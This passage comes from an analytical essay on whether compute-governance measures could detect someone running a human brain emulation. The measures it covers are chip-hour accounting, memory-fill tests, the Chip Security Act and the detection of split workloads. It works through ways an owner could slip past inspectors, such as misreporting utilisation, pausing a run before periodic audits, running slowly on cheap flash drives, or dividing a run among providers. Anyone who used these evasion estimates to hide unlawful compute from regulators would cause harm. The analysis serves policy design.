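Larger sites need tighter accounting because the emulation would use a smaller share of their chips. In a data centre with a million H100s, 1% of the chips would be enough to run it for a whole month. At NVIDIA's 40,000-GPU Rubin site, it would need 7%, or 2,800 GPUs.

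Baker and colleagues designed their accounting to detect uses of thousands of chips over several months, and they accept that a small fraction of computing may go undeclared. This makes sense for AI training, where a run of only three days may be worthless. But a person's emulation could experience three full days in that time, and a law against running it without consent would presumably prohibit running it for even an hour.

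The accounting itself will also contain errors. One method estimates chip-hours from the amount of arithmetic in the verified work:

chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%. If the inspector assumes 40% but the owner's software achieves 50%, the declared work needs only 80,000 of the 100,000 chips. The other 20,000 could hold two emulations while the declared work appears to account for every chip. If the inspector assumes 50% and an honest owner achieves only 40%, a fifth of the capacity appears unaccounted for. Power sensors could reveal chips whose load didn't match their declared work, but only if the inspector knew what load to expect from that work.

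An owner could spread the emulation across all the chips, so that none was left unexplained. Its 800 terabytes would take up 8 gigabytes on each of the 100,000 chips, a tenth of each chip's memory. Reading the synapses would use about 0.2% of each chip's memory bandwidth, and the arithmetic would be negligible. The AI service would have less room for its own data, but the owner could still attribute almost every chip-hour to it. Coordinating so many chips in real time would be difficult, and the spikes would still cross the network, where a tap might record them.

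Inspectors would therefore need to account for memory as well as time. Baker and colleagues describe a test that might do this. A device sends a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then checks that the cluster can return it. In this data centre, the test would have to fill more than 90% of the memory to leave no room for the emulation. It would also have to come without warning and cover the servers' ordinary memory, or the owner could pause the emulation, move it elsewhere and resume it after the test.

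### Objections and replies

General-purpose clouds run any program a customer brings, and reviewing every program would make them close to unusable. Baker and colleagues reply that their scheme would apply only to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips, which few customers use. For large jobs that aren't AI, they suggest writing a separate test, examining the code, or moving the job to chips that aren't specialised for AI. The last suggestion would be a mistake for emulations, because it would move them to machines that nobody monitors.

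**Inspections could expose private data and trade secrets.** Proponents answer that trusted clusters can release only a pass or fail result, and that location checks can reveal a region instead of an address. Ansari accepts that these methods help but thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. Re-running a sample of a lawful emulation also means running the person again, if only for a few seconds, so the person would have to consent to the inspection too.

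**Owners can tamper with their own chips.** Security features have a poor record against people with physical access to the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who defeated an Intel security module with a laptop, and 55 flaws that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's protective features in 2024. Ansari replies that monitoring can work even if tampering is possible, as long as tampering costs more than complying or leaves traces that inspectors can find. A national laboratory could open up and alter a few chips, but would struggle to alter thousands. This reply works better for emulations than many other replies do, because a human-scale run at normal speed needs thousands of chips. It fails if one software flaw, or a back door added at the factory, compromises all of them at once.

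**Millions of chips without these features are already in use.** Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They propose attaching taps and sensors to existing machines instead, which would still mean making and installing millions of devices if each chip needed one. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with new built-in functions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the chips would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

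That might be soon enough, since the Allen Institute expects human emulation to take a few decades and today's chips will be obsolete by then. But Ansari warns that governments can impose such features only while a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. By the time anyone can emulate a person, many more companies might make suitable chips.

**Emulations don't need AI accelerators.** Scher and Thiergart would exclude other processors from monitoring, as American export rules do, to keep the number of monitored chips manageable. Little large-scale AI training would escape monitoring as a result, because ordinary processors are poorly suited to it. But they can simulate a brain reasonably well. The mouse cortex simulation, for example, ran on Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Baker and colleagues also propose methods that don't depend on the type of chip, such as interviews, whistleblowers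 and intelligence work. These seem the best available option for ordinary processors and neuromorphic machines, though they depend on someone revealing what the machines run.

**A licence gives its issuer control over other countries' computers.** Governments are unlikely to accept chips that Washington can switch off. Some proposals would require several governments to approve a shutdown. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder version in which the chip owner's country issues the licences and the inspectors can only observe.

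### American chip-security law in late 2026

Congress has been considering a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes US House Foreign Affairs Committee; Nvidia and AMD must prevent smuggling").

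Accounts of what the bill requires differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a congressional press release, describes compulsory location verification. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the commerce secretary could waive some of the rules. The committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, helps explain the difference because its definition accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic audits. The government would have up to a year after the bill became law to require one of these for exported chips.

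Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be surprise audits, so a company could move evidence before the inspectors arrived. A company running an emulation would only have to save its state and stop the program.

Manufacturers have said little in public about whether they could comply. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests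 for comment.

Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in late 2026 the bill cleared its last obstacle to being added to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The US Senate has also passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A law on emulations could offer similar rewards, but there might be fewer potential informants. Baker and colleagues count on informants from among the hundreds of people who work on a leading AI model, whereas a few people might be able to run a finished emulation.

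Neither bill deals with what a chip is running. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act also applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not cover an American company running someone's emulation on chips that never left the country.

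## Could a small, slow or divided run go unnoticed?

Most of the checks described so far look for thousands of accelerators in one place. An emulation might escape these checks if someone ran it slowly on a few machines, divided it among several sites, or bought the hardware privately.

Nobody has run a human emulation in any of these ways, so the estimates below are extrapolations. They reuse the example of 10¹⁴ synapses stored at 8 bytes each, or 800 TB. They also assume values for the speed, price and power use of storage and servers, the delays on internet links, and the numbers and delays of nerve fibres. The measured figures are the network delay on one supercomputer, the time between exchanges in one AI training run, and the past growth of computer hardware.

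### Trading speed for size

Slowing an emulation down reduces the arithmetic and bandwidth it needs, but not the memory, because any neuron might fire next and the program must be able to look up its synapses. However, a slow emulation can keep the synapses on cheaper storage that would be too slow for running at the speed of a living brain.

Suppose an emulation's data sits on 27 flash drives that hold 30 TB each, and the program reads each drive at 10 gigabytes (GB) a second, for a total of 270 GB/s. If neurons fire once a second on average, running in real time takes 800 TB/s. The emulation would therefore run about 3,000 times slower, and one day of experience would take about eight years.

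When the drives are full, the calculation simplifies to:

slowdown = firing rate × time to read one drive from end to end.

A 30 TB drive takes 3,000 seconds to read at 10 GB/s. Multiplying that by 1 firing per second gives 3,000. The same calculation works for other kinds of storage.

| Where the synapses are | Devices needed | Time to read everything once | Time for one day of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
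| H100 memory | 10,000 chips | 0.024 seconds | 1 day, if the network keeps up |
| Server memory (4 TB per server, read at 0.5 TB/s) | 200 servers | 8 seconds | 8 days |
| Flash drives (30 TB, 10 GB/s) | 27 drives | 50 minutes | 8 years |
| Hard disks (30 TB, 0.25 GB/s) | 27 disks | 33 hours | over 300 years |

The result for flash drives depends heavily on the assumptions:

- At a firing rate of 0.1 Hz, a day of experience takes about ten months. At 10 Hz it takes 81 years.
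- With 270 drives, each a tenth full, it takes about ten months.
- At 16 bytes per synapse the data fills 54 drives, but the slowdown stays the same because the extra drives add bandwidth too.
- A time-based program that reads every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step is hopeless on drives. A single second of experience would take almost a year.

These figures count only the time spent reading. The program also has to deliver 10¹⁴ signals to neurons for each second of brain time. The 14,012-GPU Digital Brain simulation delivered roughly 370 million a second per GPU, though its chips spent much of their time waiting for other machines. At that rate, keeping up with the 27 drives would take about 90 GPUs, and a single GPU would need about 740 years to simulate a day of experience. A modern chip without those waits should do much better, but the eight-year figure is still optimistic for a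 single computer.

Learning would be another obstacle. An emulation that updates its synapses with every spike writes 400 TB for every second of experience, and flash memory wears out with rewriting. Drives that can survive one full rewrite a day for five years would last only about an hour of experience. Writing the changes less often would help, but the program would need somewhere to keep them until then.

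### Who would accept a slow emulation?

The 27 drives would be useless to someone who wanted free labour, because the emulation would take 2.7 years to complete an eight-hour working day, and hiring a person would be far cheaper. Ordinary conversation would also be impossible, because a ten-second reply would take over eight hours.

But a thief who wanted one piece of information might be willing to wait eight hours for a ten-second answer. Slowness also wouldn't protect an emulation from cruelty. If the emulation is conscious, a minute of pain presumably feels like a minute to it, even if the computer takes two days to simulate it. Someone who wanted to cause suffering, and didn't need to watch it at normal speed, could do so on very little hardware.

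Someone can keep an emulation without running it. A stored map of a person's brain wiring uses no processor time, so compute monitoring can't find it. A law against keeping stolen copies would need to rely on other evidence, such as records of who had access to the original.

With 200 servers, a reply that would take ten seconds at normal speed takes 80 seconds, which is slow but usable for written messages. These servers use ordinary processors, which most proposals for monitoring AI chips don't cover. But 200 servers are probably too few, since the smallest machine that could hold CerebroSim in its developers' tests had 4,608 nodes.

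### Why dividing a brain is harder than dividing AI training

A spike in a living brain takes from a fraction of a millisecond to tens of milliseconds to travel from one neuron to another, and a simulator has to reproduce that delay. Feng and colleagues' *OACM* defines the moment a spike takes effect as the time step at which the sending neuron fired plus the synapse's delay. The machine that holds the receiving neuron can't finish simulating that moment until the spike has arrived.

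Suppose someone puts the left half of a brain at one site and the right half at another. A message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the sites, and a spike takes 10 milliseconds to cross between the halves in the living brain. Each site can safely simulate 10 milliseconds beyond the last moment for which it has the other's spikes. It then waits 50 milliseconds for the next batch. The emulation runs at least five times slower than life:

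slowdown ≥ message delay ÷ biological delay = 50 ÷ 10 = 5.

The bandwidth needed to run the two hemispheres at separate sites is manageable. About 200 million nerve fibres connect them. If each fibre carries one spike a second and the program uses 4 bytes per spike, real-time traffic comes to 6.4 gigabits a second. At a fifth of normal speed, it falls to about 1.3 gigabits a second, which a good commercial internet connection can carry.

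Delays vary between real fibres, and the shortest delay between the sites limits how fast the emulation can run. If some spikes cross in 5 milliseconds, the slowdown doubles to a factor of ten. In the CerebroSim model, delays range from 1 to 354 time steps, so a programmer would want to divide the brain where the connections are slow.

The *OACM* method of running ahead and correcting mistakes relaxes this, but it saves time only if most of the early calculations turn out to be right. Feng and colleagues tested it within a single cluster, where messages travel quickly. (LineShine's network has a measured delay of 1.07 microseconds per hop, so a message between the two sites in the example takes almost 50,000 times as long.)

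AI training is much easier to divide than an emulation, because each site can train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes. If the two halves of an emulation exchanged spikes that rarely, simulating a day of experience would take more than 600 years.

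### Spreading an emulation over a thousand hosts

Dividing an emulation among more hosts puts less data on each but routes more of the brain's connections over the internet. With 1,000 hosts, each holds 86 million neurons and 0.8 TB of synapse data, enough to fill the memory of ten H100s.

If the program assigns neurons to hosts at random, each spike must reach nearly 700 hosts, because a neuron has about 1,160 synapses. At 4 bytes per message, each host must send about 1.9 terabits a second to run the emulation in real time. On a connection of 100 megabits a second, the emulation runs about 19,000 times slower than real time. A careful layout that sends each spike to only ten hosts cuts the traffic to about 27.5 gigabits a second per host, and the emulation then runs about 275 times slower than real time.

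Delay matters less here, even though dividing the emulation finely splits many short connections between machines. If a signal takes 1 millisecond to cross the shortest of these connections and an internet message takes 50 milliseconds, delay alone makes the run fifty times slower.

Dividing an emulation over the internet is therefore a poor way to run it quickly, but it has few drawbacks for someone who already accepts a very slow run. At 3,000 times slower than real time, 10 milliseconds of brain time last 30 seconds, so almost any connection is fast enough. The traffic between the two hemispheres falls to about 2 megabits a second, roughly that of a video call.

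### Could providers recognise the pieces?

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study a similar problem in AI training. "Compute structuring" means dividing or disguising a job to avoid regulation, much as a money launderer divides a large deposit into small ones. They conclude from stated assumptions, without experiments, that providers could probably detect it.

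In one method, each provider compares a job's total number of operations, its speed, and the bandwidth between its nodes with a threshold for each. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that exceeds any of them counts as potential training. The system then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a combined total is too high, an inspector investigates.

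Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computing it needs. This part of the argument also applies to emulations, because an emulation running at a given speed needs a minimum amount of memory and traffic that no disguise can reduce.

The paper's method is expected to fail in only one case, when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. A divided emulation can't run at a useful speed with so little exchange. The two hemispheres in the example exchange about 14 TB a day when they run five times slower than a living brain, which two providers could notice if they compared records. At 3,000 times slower, the hemispheres exchange only about 23 GB a day, which would be easy to miss.

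Someone could also divide an emulation in time by running it at one provider, saving its state and resuming it at another. Internet delay then doesn't matter. But each provider has to hold the whole brain in memory while it runs, so a limit on memory would apply to every stage. A limit on total operations would work only if somebody added up the operations from all the stages.

The method depends on conditions that may not hold for emulations. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can train the most advanced models, that providers verify their customers, and that they share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator. They say providers so far share this information only partially. Heim and colleagues think a run divided within one provider is relatively easy to detect, but one divided across several is much harder. According to Reuel and colleagues, classifying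 workloads that have been disguised by splitting them across accounts, providers or clusters is an open problem.

Few providers could rent out 10,000 H100s for a fast emulation, but a great many can rent out 27 drives. No regulator could investigate every customer who uses that much storage.

Seferis and Fist also assume that AI developers want a finished model within about 18 months. They treat a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe" because newer models will have overtaken the delayed one. A copy of a person doesn't become obsolete in the same way, and someone with a personal motive might wait ten years for one, so slowing a run down does less to prevent it.

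Rahman and Tajdari also object that the method works only if each provider can tell what kind of job it is hosting. Seferis and Fist reduce that problem by using generous thresholds and accepting false alarms. The equivalent for emulations would be a memory threshold, which wouldn't need a classifier trained on emulations.

### What it would cost to own the hardware

A private owner has no provider to compare records with. The main obstacles are the price of the machines and the power they use.

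Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices an H100 at $25,000. Including the server multiplies this by 1.64, and including networking and other cluster equipment multiplies it by a further 1.23, for a total of about $50,000 per chip. The table applies that price to the chip counts estimated earlier. The power figures are for newer Rubin GPUs at 2.5 kilowatts each, based on NVIDIA's figures for a 40,000-GPU site.

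| Emulation, running in real time | H100s | Purchase cost | Rubin GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple event-driven network, 0.8 PB | 10,000 | $0.5 billion | 2,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2025 survey, highest memory estimate, 3 PB | 37,500 | $1.9 billion | 10,400 | 26 megawatts |
| Roadmap's spiking network, 8 PB | 100,000 | $5 billion | 28,000 | 70 megawatts |
| Detailed electrophysiology, 10 PB | 10 million | $500 billion | 2.5 million | 6 gigawatts |

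The cheapest of these costs about as much as a leading supercomputer, typically $600 million according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Governments and large companies can afford one, but they would have trouble hiding it because chip makers keep sales records and a site that draws 7 megawatts needs an industrial power supply.

Running slowly makes the most detailed emulation in the table much cheaper. About 125,000 H100s, costing $6.3 billion, can hold its state. Because they would have to read that state at every time step, the emulation would run about 240 times slower than real time, and a day of experience would take eight months.

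At the other extreme, the 27 flash drives might cost between $80,000 and $240,000, at $100 to $300 per terabyte. If each drew 25 watts, the drives would together use less power than a kettle, although the computers processing the data would add to this. No power meter, satellite image or register of AI chips would single them out. Rahman recommends registering clusters by accelerator memory as well as speed. This would help find a fast emulation, but not one stored on drives.

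### When would an emulation fit in a room?

An emulation that would fill a data centre today will need less space as memory improves. Memory per chip rose about 38% a year in the four years between the H100 and Rubin. Supercomputer memory grew about 37% a year from the Earth Simulator to El Capitan, but partly because budgets and buildings got bigger, so memory per rack may grow more slowly.

The next table projects the size of a real-time emulation if memory per rack grows by 37% or 20% a year. It starts in late 2026 with racks that each have 72 Rubin GPUs and 20.7 TB of memory, and it counts ten racks as one room.

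The electrophysiology row uses different trends because memory isn't its main limit. The earlier dates assume that arithmetic speed triples every two years and memory grows by 37% a year. The later dates assume that memory bandwidth is the limit and keeps growing 1.6-fold every two years.

| Emulation | Racks in 2026 | Fits in one room | Fits in one rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple event-driven network, 0.8 PB | 39 | 2031–2034 | 2038–2047 |
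| 2025 survey, 3 PB | 145 | 2035–2041 | 2043–2054 |
| Roadmap's spiking network, 8 PB | 386 | 2038–2047 | 2046–2059 |
| Detailed electrophysiology, 10 PB | 35,000–63,000 | 2042–2064 | 2046–2074 |

Projecting past trends over decades is risky, and engineers may reach physical limits before the projected dates. But even if a real program needs four times as much memory as expected, the dates for the first three rows would be only about four years later on the faster trend and eight years later on the slower one.

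An emulation that fits in one rack could still be noticed by its power use. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs draws about 180 kilowatts, far more than a house, and future racks may draw more. But one such rack is still well below the 500 kilowatts at which EU data centres must report their energy use.

Prices should fall as well. Rahman uses a growth rate of 37% a year for the arithmetic speed that a dollar buys. If the amount of memory a dollar buys grew equally fast, the cheapest emulation in the cost table would fall from $500 million to $10 million around 2039 and $1 million around 2047. At 20% a year, it would reach those prices around 2048 and 2061.

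### How far could compression go?

Compression could bring these dates forward. A rough limit comes from counting the possible ways to wire a brain. If each of N neurons connects to k others at random, even a perfect code needs about

log₂(eN ÷ k) bits per synapse,

where e is about 2.718. With 86 billion neurons and 1,160 connections each, this comes to 27.6 bits, or about 3.4 bytes. Recording where the connections go would take about 345 TB, and one more byte for each synapse's strength would bring the total to 445 TB.

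Neurons in real brains connect mostly to others nearby rather than at random. If each neuron's partners came from only 10 million others, the total would fall from the example's 800 TB to about 280 TB. That would make the dates for a simple emulation three to six years earlier.

Going much further would require predicting a person's connections from general knowledge of human brains. That might work for features most people share, but probably not for the connections that hold an individual's memories. Replacing whole brain regions with learned approximations could save far more, though the result might not count as an emulation.

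### Will early emulations be easy to find?

A human emulation built in the next few years would probably need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips to run at normal speed. It would also be hard to divide, because spikes have to arrive on time. Both constraints would make monitoring easier, and this advantage would last longer if a faithful emulation turned out to need detailed electrophysiology.

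But the Allen Institute expects human emulation to take a few decades. If memory follows the faster trend, the hardware for every estimate in the table would fit in a single rack by 2050, unless memory bandwidth limited the most detailed one. The first human emulation might therefore not need a whole data centre, and monitors designed around today's hardware estimates could be out of date before it runs.

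Ansari warns that AI training could also become physically hard to detect within a decade if developers learn to distribute it over many sites. For emulations that run at normal speed, shrinking hardware is a bigger threat to detection than distribution, because the brain's short delays require the computers to be close together. Storage is already small and cheap enough for someone willing to wait years for an emulation to experience one day, but there is no map of a human brain to run.
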